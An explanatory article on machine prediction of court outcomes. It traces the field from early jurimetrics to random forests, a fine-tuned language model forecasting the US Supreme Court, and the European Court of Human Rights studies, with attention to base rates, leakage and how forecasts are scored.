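# Machine Prediction of Court Outcomes: Accuracy, Settlement and Access to Justice

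## What is machine prediction of court outcomes?

Machine prediction of court outcomes is the use of computer models to estimate how a court will decide a case. The model learns from many finished cases and then predicts the outcome of a pending one, usually with a probability. Political scientists were trying this on the US Supreme Court in the 1950s. Lawyers, insurers and investors in lawsuits now use such estimates for ordinary civil cases, in which one party sues another over money, contracts, injuries or property.

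### How a civil case runs, and who tries to guess its end

On its website, U.S. Courts, the US federal judiciary describes for journalists how a lawsuit usually proceeds. The party that sues, the plaintiff, files a complaint describing the wrong and the remedy it wants. The defendant generally has 21 days to file an answer, but may first file a motion to dismiss, for example because the court lacks jurisdiction or the complaint describes nothing that the law treats as a wrong. If the case survives, the two sides hand over documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, on the ground that no dispute of fact needs a trial and the law clearly favors it. If the judge grants it in full, the case is over. Otherwise, whatever remains goes to trial, where the plaintiff has to show that its claims are more likely true than not.

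The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, either by a judge's order or by a settlement, an agreement between the parties whose terms often stay private. Judges encourage settlement to avoid the cost and delay of a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. So a model that forecasts only who would win at trial doesn't predict how most cases will end. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, drew a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 US states. Plaintiffs lost 44% of them (including dismissals), won 22% and settled 34%.

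Each stage of a lawsuit requires someone to make a decision based on a guess about how the case will end. The plaintiff has to decide whether to file, and the defendant whether to accept a settlement offer. A defendant who gives the plaintiff a 30% chance of winning $1 million has more reason to accept a $200,000 offer than one who puts the chance at 10%. Lawyers advise on whether a motion is worth its cost. Insurers set aside money for claims they expect to pay, and litigation funders, who finance other people's lawsuits for a share of the proceeds, have to value a claim before investing in it.

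Most of this guessing happens in lawyers' heads. *Quantitative Legal Prediction* (Katz, 2013) lists questions that clients ask, such as "Do I have a case?" and "What is our likely exposure?", and argues that many lawyers earn their wages by answering them. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) is more reluctant to call this prediction. It points out that lawyers seldom answer with "win", "lose" or a number. They hedge because the law may change and the court may not believe their client's account. Hedging is sensible, but it doesn't make the underlying guesses good, and the earlier research that Lera and colleagues review found that litigants and their lawyers were overconfident about their own cases. A machine might therefore be useful even if it is far from perfect, as long as it predicts better than the overconfident person it advises.

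### From Holmes to the first computers

The idea that law is a matter of prediction is much older than the computer. Its best-known statement is in *The Path of the Law* (1897) by Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes asks the reader to look at the law as a bad man would, someone who cares nothing for morals but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. Such a man wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes defined law in those terms, as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this account, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. Holmes also thought that the study of law would pass from the scholar of old texts to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

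No one produced the statistics for some sixty years. Lee Loevinger, a Minnesota lawyer, coined the word "jurimetrics" in 1949 for the scientific study of legal problems, according to *Judicial Decision Making and Computers* (Harris, 1967). But in 1961, while running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, he told an American Bar Association committee that hopes of a computer giving even reasonably accurate predictions of judicial decisions were unfounded and "doomed to frustration" (Loevinger, 1961, *Jurimetrics*).

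The political scientist Fred Kort had already tried this. Kort (1957), in *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically*, used a quarter-century of Supreme Court cases about whether a criminal defendant had been entitled to a lawyer. He picked out the facts that seemed to matter, used some of the cases to give each fact a numerical value, and predicted the remaining cases from the totals. He reported that the predictions were correct, even though twenty-five different justices had sat on the Court over the period. The method involved a good deal of manual adjustment. For example, one constant had to be at least 5 because a single case, De Meerleer v. Michigan, would otherwise have produced negative values. Kort also used the facts that the justices had stressed in their opinions, which did not exist until the Court had decided the cases.

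Ulmer, in *Quantitative Analysis of Judicial Processes*, proposed something tidier in 1963. His starting point was that courts show regularities which anyone can count: in the Supreme Court's 1958 term the federal government won 75% of the cases with opinions in which it took part, and businesses won 22%. To get from regularities to a prediction he used a discriminant function,

D = A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + Aₘxₘ

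where each x is a fact about the case expressed as a number and each A is the weight of that fact. The analyst solves for the weights that push the scores of won cases and lost cases as far apart as possible. A new case then gets its own score, and the prediction depends on which group the score falls in. Ulmer tried this on nineteen search-and-seizure cases and thought the results promising. Kort's analyses had used between 19 and 26 facts each. The trouble is that with about as many weights as cases, a formula of this kind can separate almost any set of wins from almost any set of losses, and a clean separation is then poor evidence about the twentieth case. Ulmer himself conceded that nobody had an agreed way to say which facts to use, or how many. Larger samples helped somewhat. Nagel (1965), in *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively*, compared three standard statistical methods on 149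 civil liberties cases.

Kort and Reed Lawlor, another early enthusiast, believed they had found a consistent pattern in the Supreme Court's right-to-counsel cases, which most legal commentators saw as close to arbitrary. In 1963, the Court upset this original experiment when it unanimously overruled the precedent behind those cases in Gideon v. Wainwright. In the *Foreword* to a symposium on jurimetrics that he edited, the legal scholar Hans Baade (1963) argued that if the justices had been impressed by the statistical pattern, they might have adopted it as their rule and kept applying it, and that area of law would have stopped developing.

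### How a model is built

Today's models differ from Kort's mainly in scale and in how their builders check them. The builder turns each past case into a row of numbers, called features, and labels it with its known outcome. The builder then trains a program, called a classifier, to match the labels as closely as possible, and tests it on cases that were not used in training. This test addresses the nineteen-case problem, because a classifier that has merely memorized its examples will do badly on new ones.

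Lera and colleagues did this with 835,190 filings and court orders. They had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about each document (what area of law, what relief, which motions were pending) and write a short summary. They converted the texts into lists of 384 numbers, with similar lists for documents that had similar stories or arguments. They used these lists to find the 10, 50 or 1,000 resolved cases most similar to each filing and record how often plaintiffs had won. Adding the track records of judges and law firms brought the total to 98 features per document. The classifier was a set of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no splits. The trees were built one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For every filing, the classifier returns the probabilities that the plaintiff wins, that the plaintiff loses, and that the case settles.

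The model's inputs excluded the filing that recorded the outcome and everything dated on or after it. The similar cases and track records came only from cases resolved before the new one began. The test was also chronological, which means the model was trained on earlier cases (the earliest 80%) and tested only on later ones (the latest 20%). If the cases had been shuffled at random, the model could have used cases from 2020 to predict outcomes in 2015, when no litigant would have had that information.

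Developers present a case to the model in three main ways. The oldest is coded features, where people (or now language models) fill in a fixed list of facts. Ashley (2017), in *Models for Predicting Legal Outcomes*, mentions features such as the names of judges and law firms, information about judges' attitudes, and historical trends in decisions. Coding is laborious, and the model can use only the facts someone chose to record.

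Other models work from text. The builder trains a classifier on the words of court documents and the case outcomes, and it learns the patterns that link them. This takes less work and has produced many studies, but whether such a model can forecast depends on when the text was written. A forecast estimates a decision using only information available beforehand. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found 12 whose data suited that purpose. Most of the others took their text from the finished judgment, which lets information about the outcome into the inputs, a problem called leakage.

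The newest approach requires no special training. The user describes a case to a general language model, of the kind behind a chatbot, and asks how it will end. This is hard to test because the model's training text may include the judgment itself or news reports about it, so a correct answer may reflect memorization rather than prediction. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, illustrate the problem with programming puzzles. In one informal check from 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems published before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones. That result doesn't show how well current models solve puzzles, but memorization remains a problem for anyone testing them on old court cases. The obvious precaution is to use only cases decided after the training data ends. Accuracy can also depend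 on how the prompt is arranged. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which merely reordering the examples in a prompt changed accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

### How to score a forecast

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, and it means very little without the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs. If petitioners, the parties who bring the appeal, win 66 out of 100 appeals, a rule of always predicting that the petitioner wins is right 66% of the time without any knowledge of the cases. A model that scores 70% on these appeals gets four more cases right than this rule. If petitioners had won only half of the appeals, a model with 70% accuracy would get 20 more right than the rule.

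In Lera and colleagues' study of civil lawsuits, the model correctly predicted which of three outcomes occurred for 61% of the filings in the test set, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". In the sample as a whole, the most common outcome was a loss for the plaintiff rather than a settlement, which is a good reason to take the base rate from the same test data as the accuracy.

Accuracy also hides which mistakes a model makes. When this model predicted a win for the plaintiff it was right 77% of the time, a figure known as precision. But it picked out only 40% of the filings from cases that plaintiffs did win, which is its recall. The F1 score rolls the two into one number between 0 and 1:

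F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For plaintiffs' wins, that is about 0.53. F1 can be as misleading as accuracy. In the 100 appeals, always guessing "petitioner" has a precision of 66% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 score for petitioners' wins is 0.80, which looks respectable. Its score for respondents' wins is zero because it never predicts one. The average of the two scores is 0.40, and careful researchers report this kind of average.

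For someone deciding whether to accept an offer, the probability of winning usually matters more than the predicted verdict. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. The civil model's most confident forecasts were accurate. When it gave plaintiffs more than a 90% chance of winning, they won 97% of the time, and when it gave them more than a 90% chance of losing, they lost 95% of the time. Only about one filing in twenty received a forecast that confident. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gave each of the 100 appeals a 66% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help a lawyer choose which of two appeals to bring.

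### Predicting, advising and replacing a judge

People often confuse forecasting with two more ambitious ideas, replacing the judge and advising the judge. Anthony D'Amato explores the first as a thought experiment in his 1977 essay *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* He assumes that somebody has found an algorithm that settles even the hardest cases according to existing law, and asks what would be gained or lost if computers decided all cases. Bex and Prakken (2021) consider the second in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* They examine proposals to give judges a predictor as a drafting aid, or as a "monitor" that shows what similar past cases would suggest. Medvedeva and McBride reject both uses, arguing that judges should be independent and base their decisions on law.

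In machine prediction of court outcomes, as the term is ordinarily used, the judge still decides the case and someone outside the court tries to forecast the result. A forecast is judged by a different standard from a decision, because it is good if it matches what the judge does, even when the judge is mistaken. In 1962 the lawyer Frederick Bernays Wiener attacked a list of 45 facts that computer enthusiasts had drawn up to explain the right-to-counsel decisions. One of the facts was that a case came from Alabama, and Wiener thought it a sleazy insult to suggest that this carried any weight. Ulmer answered that whether it did was an empirical matter, and that all that mattered was whether knowing it helped to predict the outcome. Ulmer was right about forecasting. A lawyer deciding whether to appeal could reasonably consider any Alabama effect, but no judge could give it as a reason for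 a decision.

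## How well can machines predict the US Supreme Court?

The Supreme Court is a convenient place to test a predictor, and researchers have kept doing so since Kort's day. The same nine justices hear nearly every case, so a forecaster knows long in advance who will vote. A case begins when the side that lost in a lower court, the petitioner, asks the Court to hear it. Thousands of petitioners ask each year, but in recent terms the Court has given a full hearing to only fifty or sixty cases. Both sides file written arguments, called briefs, and their lawyers then answer the justices' questions at a public hearing, called the oral argument. Weeks or months later, the Court announces its decision, usually to reverse or affirm the lower court, and the public can see how each justice voted. Terms begin in October, so the 2024 term ran from October 2024 to the summer of 2025.

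Petitioners usually win. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts their historical share at 66% or more, and mentions one theory that this is because the justices have more to gain from overturning a decision than from upholding it. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, counted reversals in 63% of cases over the 35 terms up to 2015. In the 2024 term the rate was 73%, or 41 of the 56 cases that Stiglitz (2026) examined in *The Predictable Court*. A machine therefore has to beat the accuracy of predicting reversal every time, which is about two in three, and in some years nearly three in four.

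### The 2002 contest

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of 83 legal experts, all made before the Court decided the cases of its 2002 term. The model used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent (the side defending the lower court's decision), whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim.

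The model turned these facts into votes with classification trees. To grow a tree, a program takes a justice's past votes and finds the yes-or-no question, such as whether the lower court's decision was liberal, that best separates the votes to reverse from the votes to affirm. It splits the votes into two groups by the answer, then repeats the process within each group until more questions stop helping. A new case is sorted by the same questions, and the group it ends up in determines the justice's predicted vote. Some justices' trees also used the predicted votes of their colleagues. The model predicted a reversal if it predicted that at least five justices would vote to reverse. The same nine justices had sat together since 1994, which, as Katz and colleagues point out, gave the program an unusually large set of votes to learn from.

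The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. They predicted only cases in their own fields, and did so before oral argument so that they had roughly the same information as the model. Stiglitz reports that the model was right in about 75% of cases and the individual experts in 59%. Taking the majority prediction of the experts on each case raised their accuracy to 66%. The long-run reversal rate is 63%, so someone who always predicted reversal could expect to beat the average expert and come close to the expert majority.

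Yet on individual votes the experts and the model were about equally accurate, at 68% and 67%. They could still end up 16 points apart on cases because only some wrong votes change the predicted winner. Suppose the Court reverses one case by 5–4 and another by 9–0. In the 5–4 case, a forecaster who misplaces one member of the majority gets eight votes right but the winner wrong. In the 9–0 case, a forecaster who expects a 5–4 reversal gets four votes wrong but the winner right. Over both cases, that makes 13 correct votes out of 18, or 72%, but only one correct winner out of two. More of the experts' errors than the model's were on votes that changed the predicted winner.

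The 2002 model's success doesn't carry over to the present Court. Stiglitz rebuilt the model and ran it on the 2024 term, where it got 72% of cases right, one percentage point less than predicting reversal every time. The current nine justices had sat together for only two earlier terms, so Stiglitz changed the original model by training it on votes since 2010 and no longer having its decision trees use colleagues' votes. A version trained only on the two terms got 70%.

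### Two centuries, one term at a time

Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would keep working when the justices changed. They started from the Supreme Court Database, in which scholars have coded up to 240 facts about every case, and turned each categorical fact into yes-or-no columns. The Court's reason for taking a case, for example, has 13 possible values and becomes 13 columns. They then added columns that summarize past behavior: how often each justice had voted to reverse, how far left or right those votes leaned, how often the justice dissented, and how far the lower court's decision lay from the justice's usual position. In total, about 1,500 columns described each vote.

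The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. A single tree may fit a chance pattern, such as a run of odd decisions from one appeals court, but averaging over many trees reduces the effect of such patterns. The model predicted each term using only data from earlier terms. The simulation began in 1816 with 125 trees, added five trees a term, and grew a new forest when the Court's membership changed. The model predicted a reversal when most of the predicted votes in a case were to reverse.

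Katz and colleagues' random forest model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, and 71.9% of the justices' votes. They compared it with a baseline that predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten terms. Always predicting a reversal would have been too weak a baseline, because the Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of that period. The ten-term baseline gets 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes right, so the model leads by under three percentage points on cases and almost six on votes. With so many cases, a three-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may understate the model's advantage, since Katz and colleagues chose the ten-term window because it worked nearly best in hindsight.

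The random forest's lead shrank under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, the period most relevant to lawyers today. It did worse against both the ten-term rule and "always reverse" than it had for most of the previous century.

One of the columns records how long the Court has taken since oral argument, which helps prediction because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. Katz and colleagues defend including it by pointing out that a forecaster can also count the days and update the prediction while a case is pending. But the full count is known only just before the decision, so a score that relies on it measures the accuracy of last-minute forecasts. When Stiglitz ran the forest on the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right with all its columns and 73% with only those available at the time of argument, a difference of about one case. "Always reverse" also scored 73%.

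### The crowd

Meanwhile, people playing in a prediction league for fun had been getting better scores. Josh Blackman, a law professor and one of the forest's three creators, launched the league, FantasySCOTUS, in 2009. Players predict how each justice will vote, and the site combines their answers into a crowd forecast. In *Justice Alito*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman recalls that the best players got up to 85% of cases right, while the algorithm he built with colleagues got about 70% at its peak around 2016.

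The crowd's accuracy varies from term to term. It predicted 81%, 75% and 83% of cases correctly in the 2021, 2022 and 2023 terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*. In the 2024 term, its accuracy fell to 76% of 55 cases, as Blackman reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025).

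Muzyka, the winner that year, was a politics student from St. Petersburg, Russia, with no legal training. He listens to every oral argument and focuses most on friendly questions. He explained that justices press both sides on their weak points but seldom help a lawyer they are going to vote against. He finds technical cases about the wording of statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often come to them without firm views. His published score was 4,840 points out of 4,950, which at ten points a vote would mean that he missed only 11 votes all term. That is hard to reconcile with Blackman's remark about the best players, and in any case the winner of a large contest is a poor guide to how well a careful forecaster can expect to do.

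The FantasySCOTUS crowd has a big advantage over the experts of 2002 because players can change their predictions until the Court releases its decision. This lets them use the oral argument, the press coverage and how long the Court is taking to decide.

### A language model trained on the justices

Stiglitz's model is the most serious attempt so far to beat that crowd. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it works from the case documents instead of the hand-coded facts that earlier models needed.

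Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript for each of the roughly one thousand cases since the 2010 term. Language models then extracted details that seemed useful: the legal stakes of ruling either way, how often each justice questioned each side, whether the questions were hostile, and who interrupted whom. Stiglitz used this material to fine-tune Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, which means continuing its training on one narrow task, in this case predicting one justice's vote in one case. The model outputs a probability, such as a 70% chance that Justice Gorsuch votes to reverse.

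To turn the nine justices' probabilities into a prediction for the case, a computer simulates the vote 10,000 times. In each round, it draws each justice's vote at random according to that justice's probability, but also pushes all nine votes in the same direction because justices tend to move together. The share of rounds that end in a reversal is the case's probability of reversal.

Stiglitz gave the model no news commentary, crowd predictions or information from after the oral argument, including the date of the decision. Stiglitz trained the model on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. Kaufman and colleagues used a less strict test in 2019, when they reported predicting 74% of cases correctly after shuffling them at random instead of separating them by date. Llama 3.1 is unlikely to have memorized the outcomes in Stiglitz's test, since Meta released it before the 2024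 term began. The language models that extracted the information are a greater concern. If the training data for any of them included news of a ruling, its summary of the briefs might have favored the winning side.

These are the results for the 2024 term, all from Stiglitz:

| Forecaster | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| The 2002 model, adapted | 72% | 68% |
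| The forest of Katz and colleagues, using facts available at argument | 73% | 68% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | about 80% |

### What is 82% worth?

The model predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly, while always predicting "reverse" would have been correct in 41. The five-case difference comes from the nine cases where the model predicted an affirmance. It was right in seven of them and wrong in two.

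If nine cases were picked at random from that term, the chance that seven or more would be affirmances is less than one in a thousand. So the model can clearly recognize some affirmances. It is less certain whether the model is more accurate than the lazy rule in the long run, because the comparison depends entirely on those nine predictions, and coin tosses would get at least seven of nine right about one time in eleven.

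The standard margin of error leads to the same place. For an accuracy of p measured on n cases it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and with p = 0.82 and n = 56 it comes to 10 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 92% could easily have produced this score. That range includes the 73% of "always reverse", the crowd's 76% in the same term, and the 83% that the crowd had scored a year earlier.

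The model's lead over the crowd is smaller than 82 against 76 suggests. Stiglitz groups 54 of the cases by final vote and gives both forecasters' accuracy for each group. Adding up the groups gives 44 correct cases for the model and 42 for the crowd. The two did equally well on unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 cases, and the model's lead comes from one 8–1 case and one 7–2 case. The crowd was still ahead on individual votes. But the model had to predict at the end of oral argument, while players could wait for months. Matching the crowd under that handicap is impressive, though it is too early to say that the model has passed it.

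The model's probabilities may be more useful than its yes-or-no predictions. Stiglitz scores them with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability of reversal and what happened (1 for a reversal, 0 for an affirmance) and averages the result over all votes, so lower is better. The model scores 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain that every vote will be for reversal, but no sensible forecaster would be that certain. A fairer comparison is a forecaster who gives every vote a 65% chance of reversal and would score about 0.23, which makes the model's improvement smaller. The model was also well calibrated, as its probabilities for votes differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. It was right in every case where it was at least 75% sure. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would normally get a few of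 those wrong, so the model may be slightly too cautious, though one term has too few cases to tell.

### What the machine gets from oral argument

When Stiglitz trained a second version of the model on the same cases without the oral argument, its accuracy fell from 82% to 71% (see table). It predicted 40 cases correctly, one fewer than the "always reverse" rule. In this term, then, the model's whole advantage over that rule came from the justices' questions. By the time of oral argument, the parties have written their briefs and paid for most of the work. A litigant deciding whether to petition the Court would not yet have the most informative part of the forecast.

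Lawyers have long suspected that justices' questions at oral argument reveal how they will vote. Roberts, in an article from around the time he joined the Court, looked at 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of them. In Stiglitz's comparison, adding the oral argument raised the model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without the argument, the model predicted Gorsuch's votes correctly only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Muzyka, who judged by ear, had also named Sotomayor and Jackson as easy to read, but he included Alito, for whom the argument barely improved the model's accuracy.

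The model also missed five of the term's six unanimous affirmances and both of its 5–4 affirmances. When the documents contain no strong signal, it predicts a reversal, which is the more likely outcome. It was most accurate in June, when the Court usually issues its most controversial decisions, getting 90% of cases right, compared with 67% in March, April and May. The June cases are often bitter, but the justices tend to divide along familiar lines. The model was least accurate in criminal procedure, where it got six of ten cases right. All of these breakdowns involve so few cases that a couple of different rulings would have changed the pattern.

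### Asking a chatbot

Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Haim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, prompted several general language models to predict the 2023 term. Stiglitz reports that the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly less than the crowd that year. The best of them did about as well as Stiglitz's fine-tuned model did on the next term. However, the models may have memorized the outcomes, since the Court had decided those cases by the summer of 2024.

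Stillwell and Harrington's *Predicting the Court* (2026) avoided this by using models released before the 2025 term began. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued that term. Some of their predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the paper concludes that the usual measures overstated their skill. Much of their success in predicting individual votes came from the Court's usual ideological line-up and had little to do with the particular case.

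A forecaster can get a decent score on votes without understanding the case. The Court has six conservative justices and three liberal ones, so a forecaster could read nothing and always put the six on one side and the three on the other. When a case does split that way, the forecaster can get all nine votes right. If the Court is unanimous for the side the six were expected to favor, the forecaster still gets six votes and the winner right. "Always reverse" is therefore too weak a baseline for a model that can identify the conservative justices. A better test would measure how much the model improves on this six-against-three rule.

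The models' errors support this reading. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. In Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, an author describes a less formal test with a similar result. Given the briefs from the 2024 term, a popular AI model predicted unanimous decisions in 21% of cases, half the actual figure of 42%. Stiglitz's fine-tuned model also missed some unanimous affirmances, including TikTok v. Garland, a politically contentious case over the law that threatened to ban the video app.

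So a chatbot's forecast may be most misleading in politically charged cases. A client who hears that the Court will split 6–3 along party lines might put all their effort into the constitutional argument and neglect a duller point about jurisdiction on which all nine justices would agree.

### Single cases

The Economist has run an AI forecaster called SCOTUSbot since the summer of 2025. In the spring of 2026 it correctly predicted that President Trump would lose the case over his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. Justice Sotomayor said that AI's ability to foresee rulings "shows we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. But the birthright citizenship ruling was not hard to predict. Feldman recounts that a Washington Post analysis had rated the administration's chances as extremely low even before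 the argument.

Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete with The Economist's models on several cases of the 2025 term. The right way to compare people and machines is to collect their forecasts on the same questions in advance. But the contest concentrated on the most consequential cases, which may be easier to predict than the rest, judging by Muzyka and Stiglitz's June figures.

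Chatrie v. United States was harder. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a geofence warrant, which made Google hand over location records for phones near the bank. The records helped convict Okello Chatrie, who argued that obtaining them violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. After the oral argument, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) tested three commercial legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, using the same briefs, transcript and prompt for each. The answers were published on June 17, while the case was still pending. All three products predicted that Chatrie would win a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2.

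Many people would have predicted otherwise. Fourteen of the fifteen appeals judges had voted to affirm, and the Associated Press had reported after the argument that the justices seemed inclined to let police keep using such warrants. According to Feldman, the Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. One account called the ruling somewhat surprising.

The products predicted the Court's answer to the central constitutional question better than the press did, although none of them predicted a 6–3 vote. But a finding that there was a search does not by itself mean a reversal. Some of the appeals judges had thought the evidence could stand even if the search was unlawful, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie was also the petitioner, so a rule of always predicting reversal would have picked his side too. The lawyers who conducted the test ran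 each product only once, declined to say which product gave which answer, and warned that a single case can't establish that a tool is reliable.

### Newer models

These tests all used models that are now old. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the four that Stillwell and Harrington tested date from 2025. Since then, AI forecasters have caught up with the best human forecasters on general questions about politics and world events, and have beaten them in some contests. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialized systems. Blackman has largely given up on his own algorithm, because coding each case took hours and an AI agent can now do far better without it. Today's best models would probably score higher on Supreme Court cases than any figure in the table.

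Showing that one forecaster is more accurate than another will take years. The Court decided 57 argued cases by written opinion in the 2025 term, according to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*. If two forecasters have true accuracies of 82% and 76%, and their errors are unrelated, a gap of that size exceeds the margin of error only after about 350 cases, or six terms. Comparing them case by case would shorten the wait somewhat, but in six years the Court may well have new justices, and a forecaster's record with the old ones would be a weaker guide to its accuracy on the next case.

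## What did the studies of the European Court of Human Rights measure?

Researchers who want to forecast US Supreme Court decisions can read the briefs and the argument transcript before the justices rule. Few courts publish so much so early, but many put thousands of finished judgments online, and most researchers who try to predict court decisions have worked with those. They often choose the European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, because its judgments are free to download and follow a fixed layout. At least 27 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed tried to predict its decisions.

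The Court hears complaints, almost all from individuals, that a European state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Each article of the Convention protects a particular right, and the Court rules on whether the state violated that article, which gives a model a yes-or-no outcome to predict.

### The "robot judge"

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used 584 cases about Article 3 (the prohibition of torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trials) and Article 8 (private and family life). They chose the cases so that the Court had found a violation in half of them, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time.

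The researchers first deleted the part of each judgment that announces the result. They then took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words from the remaining text and recorded how often each appeared in each case. They also grouped sequences that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". One topic, for example, concerned long prison sentences, which the Court seldom treats as inhuman.

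The classifier was a support vector machine, which treats each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between violations and non-violations. It predicts the outcome of a new case by which side of the boundary the case falls on. As in Ulmer's 1963 formula, each feature has a single weight, so a researcher can see which words counted toward a prediction of "violation". Aletras and colleagues trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had been tested.

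The best version was right in 79% of cases on average, with 75% for Article 3, 84% for Article 6 (which had only 80 cases) and 78% for Article 8. The science news site Phys.org reported the result under the headline *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), and Legal Futures, a British news site for lawyers, called its report *The robot judge*. Aletras was more modest, telling the press, "We don't see AI replacing judges or lawyers".

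The most useful single section of the judgments was the account of what happened to the applicant, which gave 76% accuracy by itself. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But the Court writes that account as part of a judgment that has to justify its decision. If a prisoner complains that guards beat him, a judge who believes him will probably describe the medical report in detail, while one who doesn't may dwell on the contradictions in his story. A machine trained on such accounts can learn how judges write up a violation, which doesn't help a lawyer whose case the Court has not yet written up.

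Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this, explaining that they used judgments as a stand-in because they couldn't get the applications and briefs. They also argued that the stand-in was fair. The Strasbourg Court usually takes its facts from national courts that have already heard the case, it can hardly leave out crucial events without looking biased, and the parties seldom dispute its account. These arguments are sensible, especially the one about national courts, but they don't establish how much the outcome affects the text. Finding that out required running the same test on documents written before the decision.

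There was also a problem with how the judgments had been divided into sections. Predictions from the legal arguments section were the least accurate, at 62%. Aletras and colleagues explained that many cases had no such section because the Court had found them inadmissible, which counted as a non-violation. This can't fully explain the missing sections, because by their own count 360 of the 584 cases lacked one and only 292 were non-violations, so at least 68 judgments that found a violation lacked one too. Their program may have failed to recognize the section in those judgments. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome had stayed in the input, which made the results look better than they were.

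Even without these flaws, an applicant could not have taken 79% as the chance that a prediction about their own case would be correct, because all 584 cases had passed the Court's first screening and most applications don't. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the Court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible in 2020 and decided 1,901. Predicting that every application would be dismissed would have been correct about 95% of the time.

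### Identifying, categorizing and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) proposed separate names for the different tasks that researchers had been calling prediction.

Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it. A researcher could use a program to do this for thousands of judgments to find how often tenants lose eviction cases, and should expect it to be right nearly every time. Outcome-based categorization means sorting decided cases by their result, using parts of the judgment other than the stated result, as Aletras and colleagues did. It can show which facts tend to go with which result, but it has no practical use as a prediction because anyone who has the judgment can read the result. Outcome forecasting means predicting the result using only information that was available before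 the decision.

The confusion comes partly from the word "prediction". In machine learning it means assigning a label to an example the model hasn't seen, even if the example is ten years old, while lawyers take it to mean forecasting the future. Medvedeva and McBride think the problem isn't only one of vocabulary, since a lawyer advising a client can't supply a categorizer with the input it needs.

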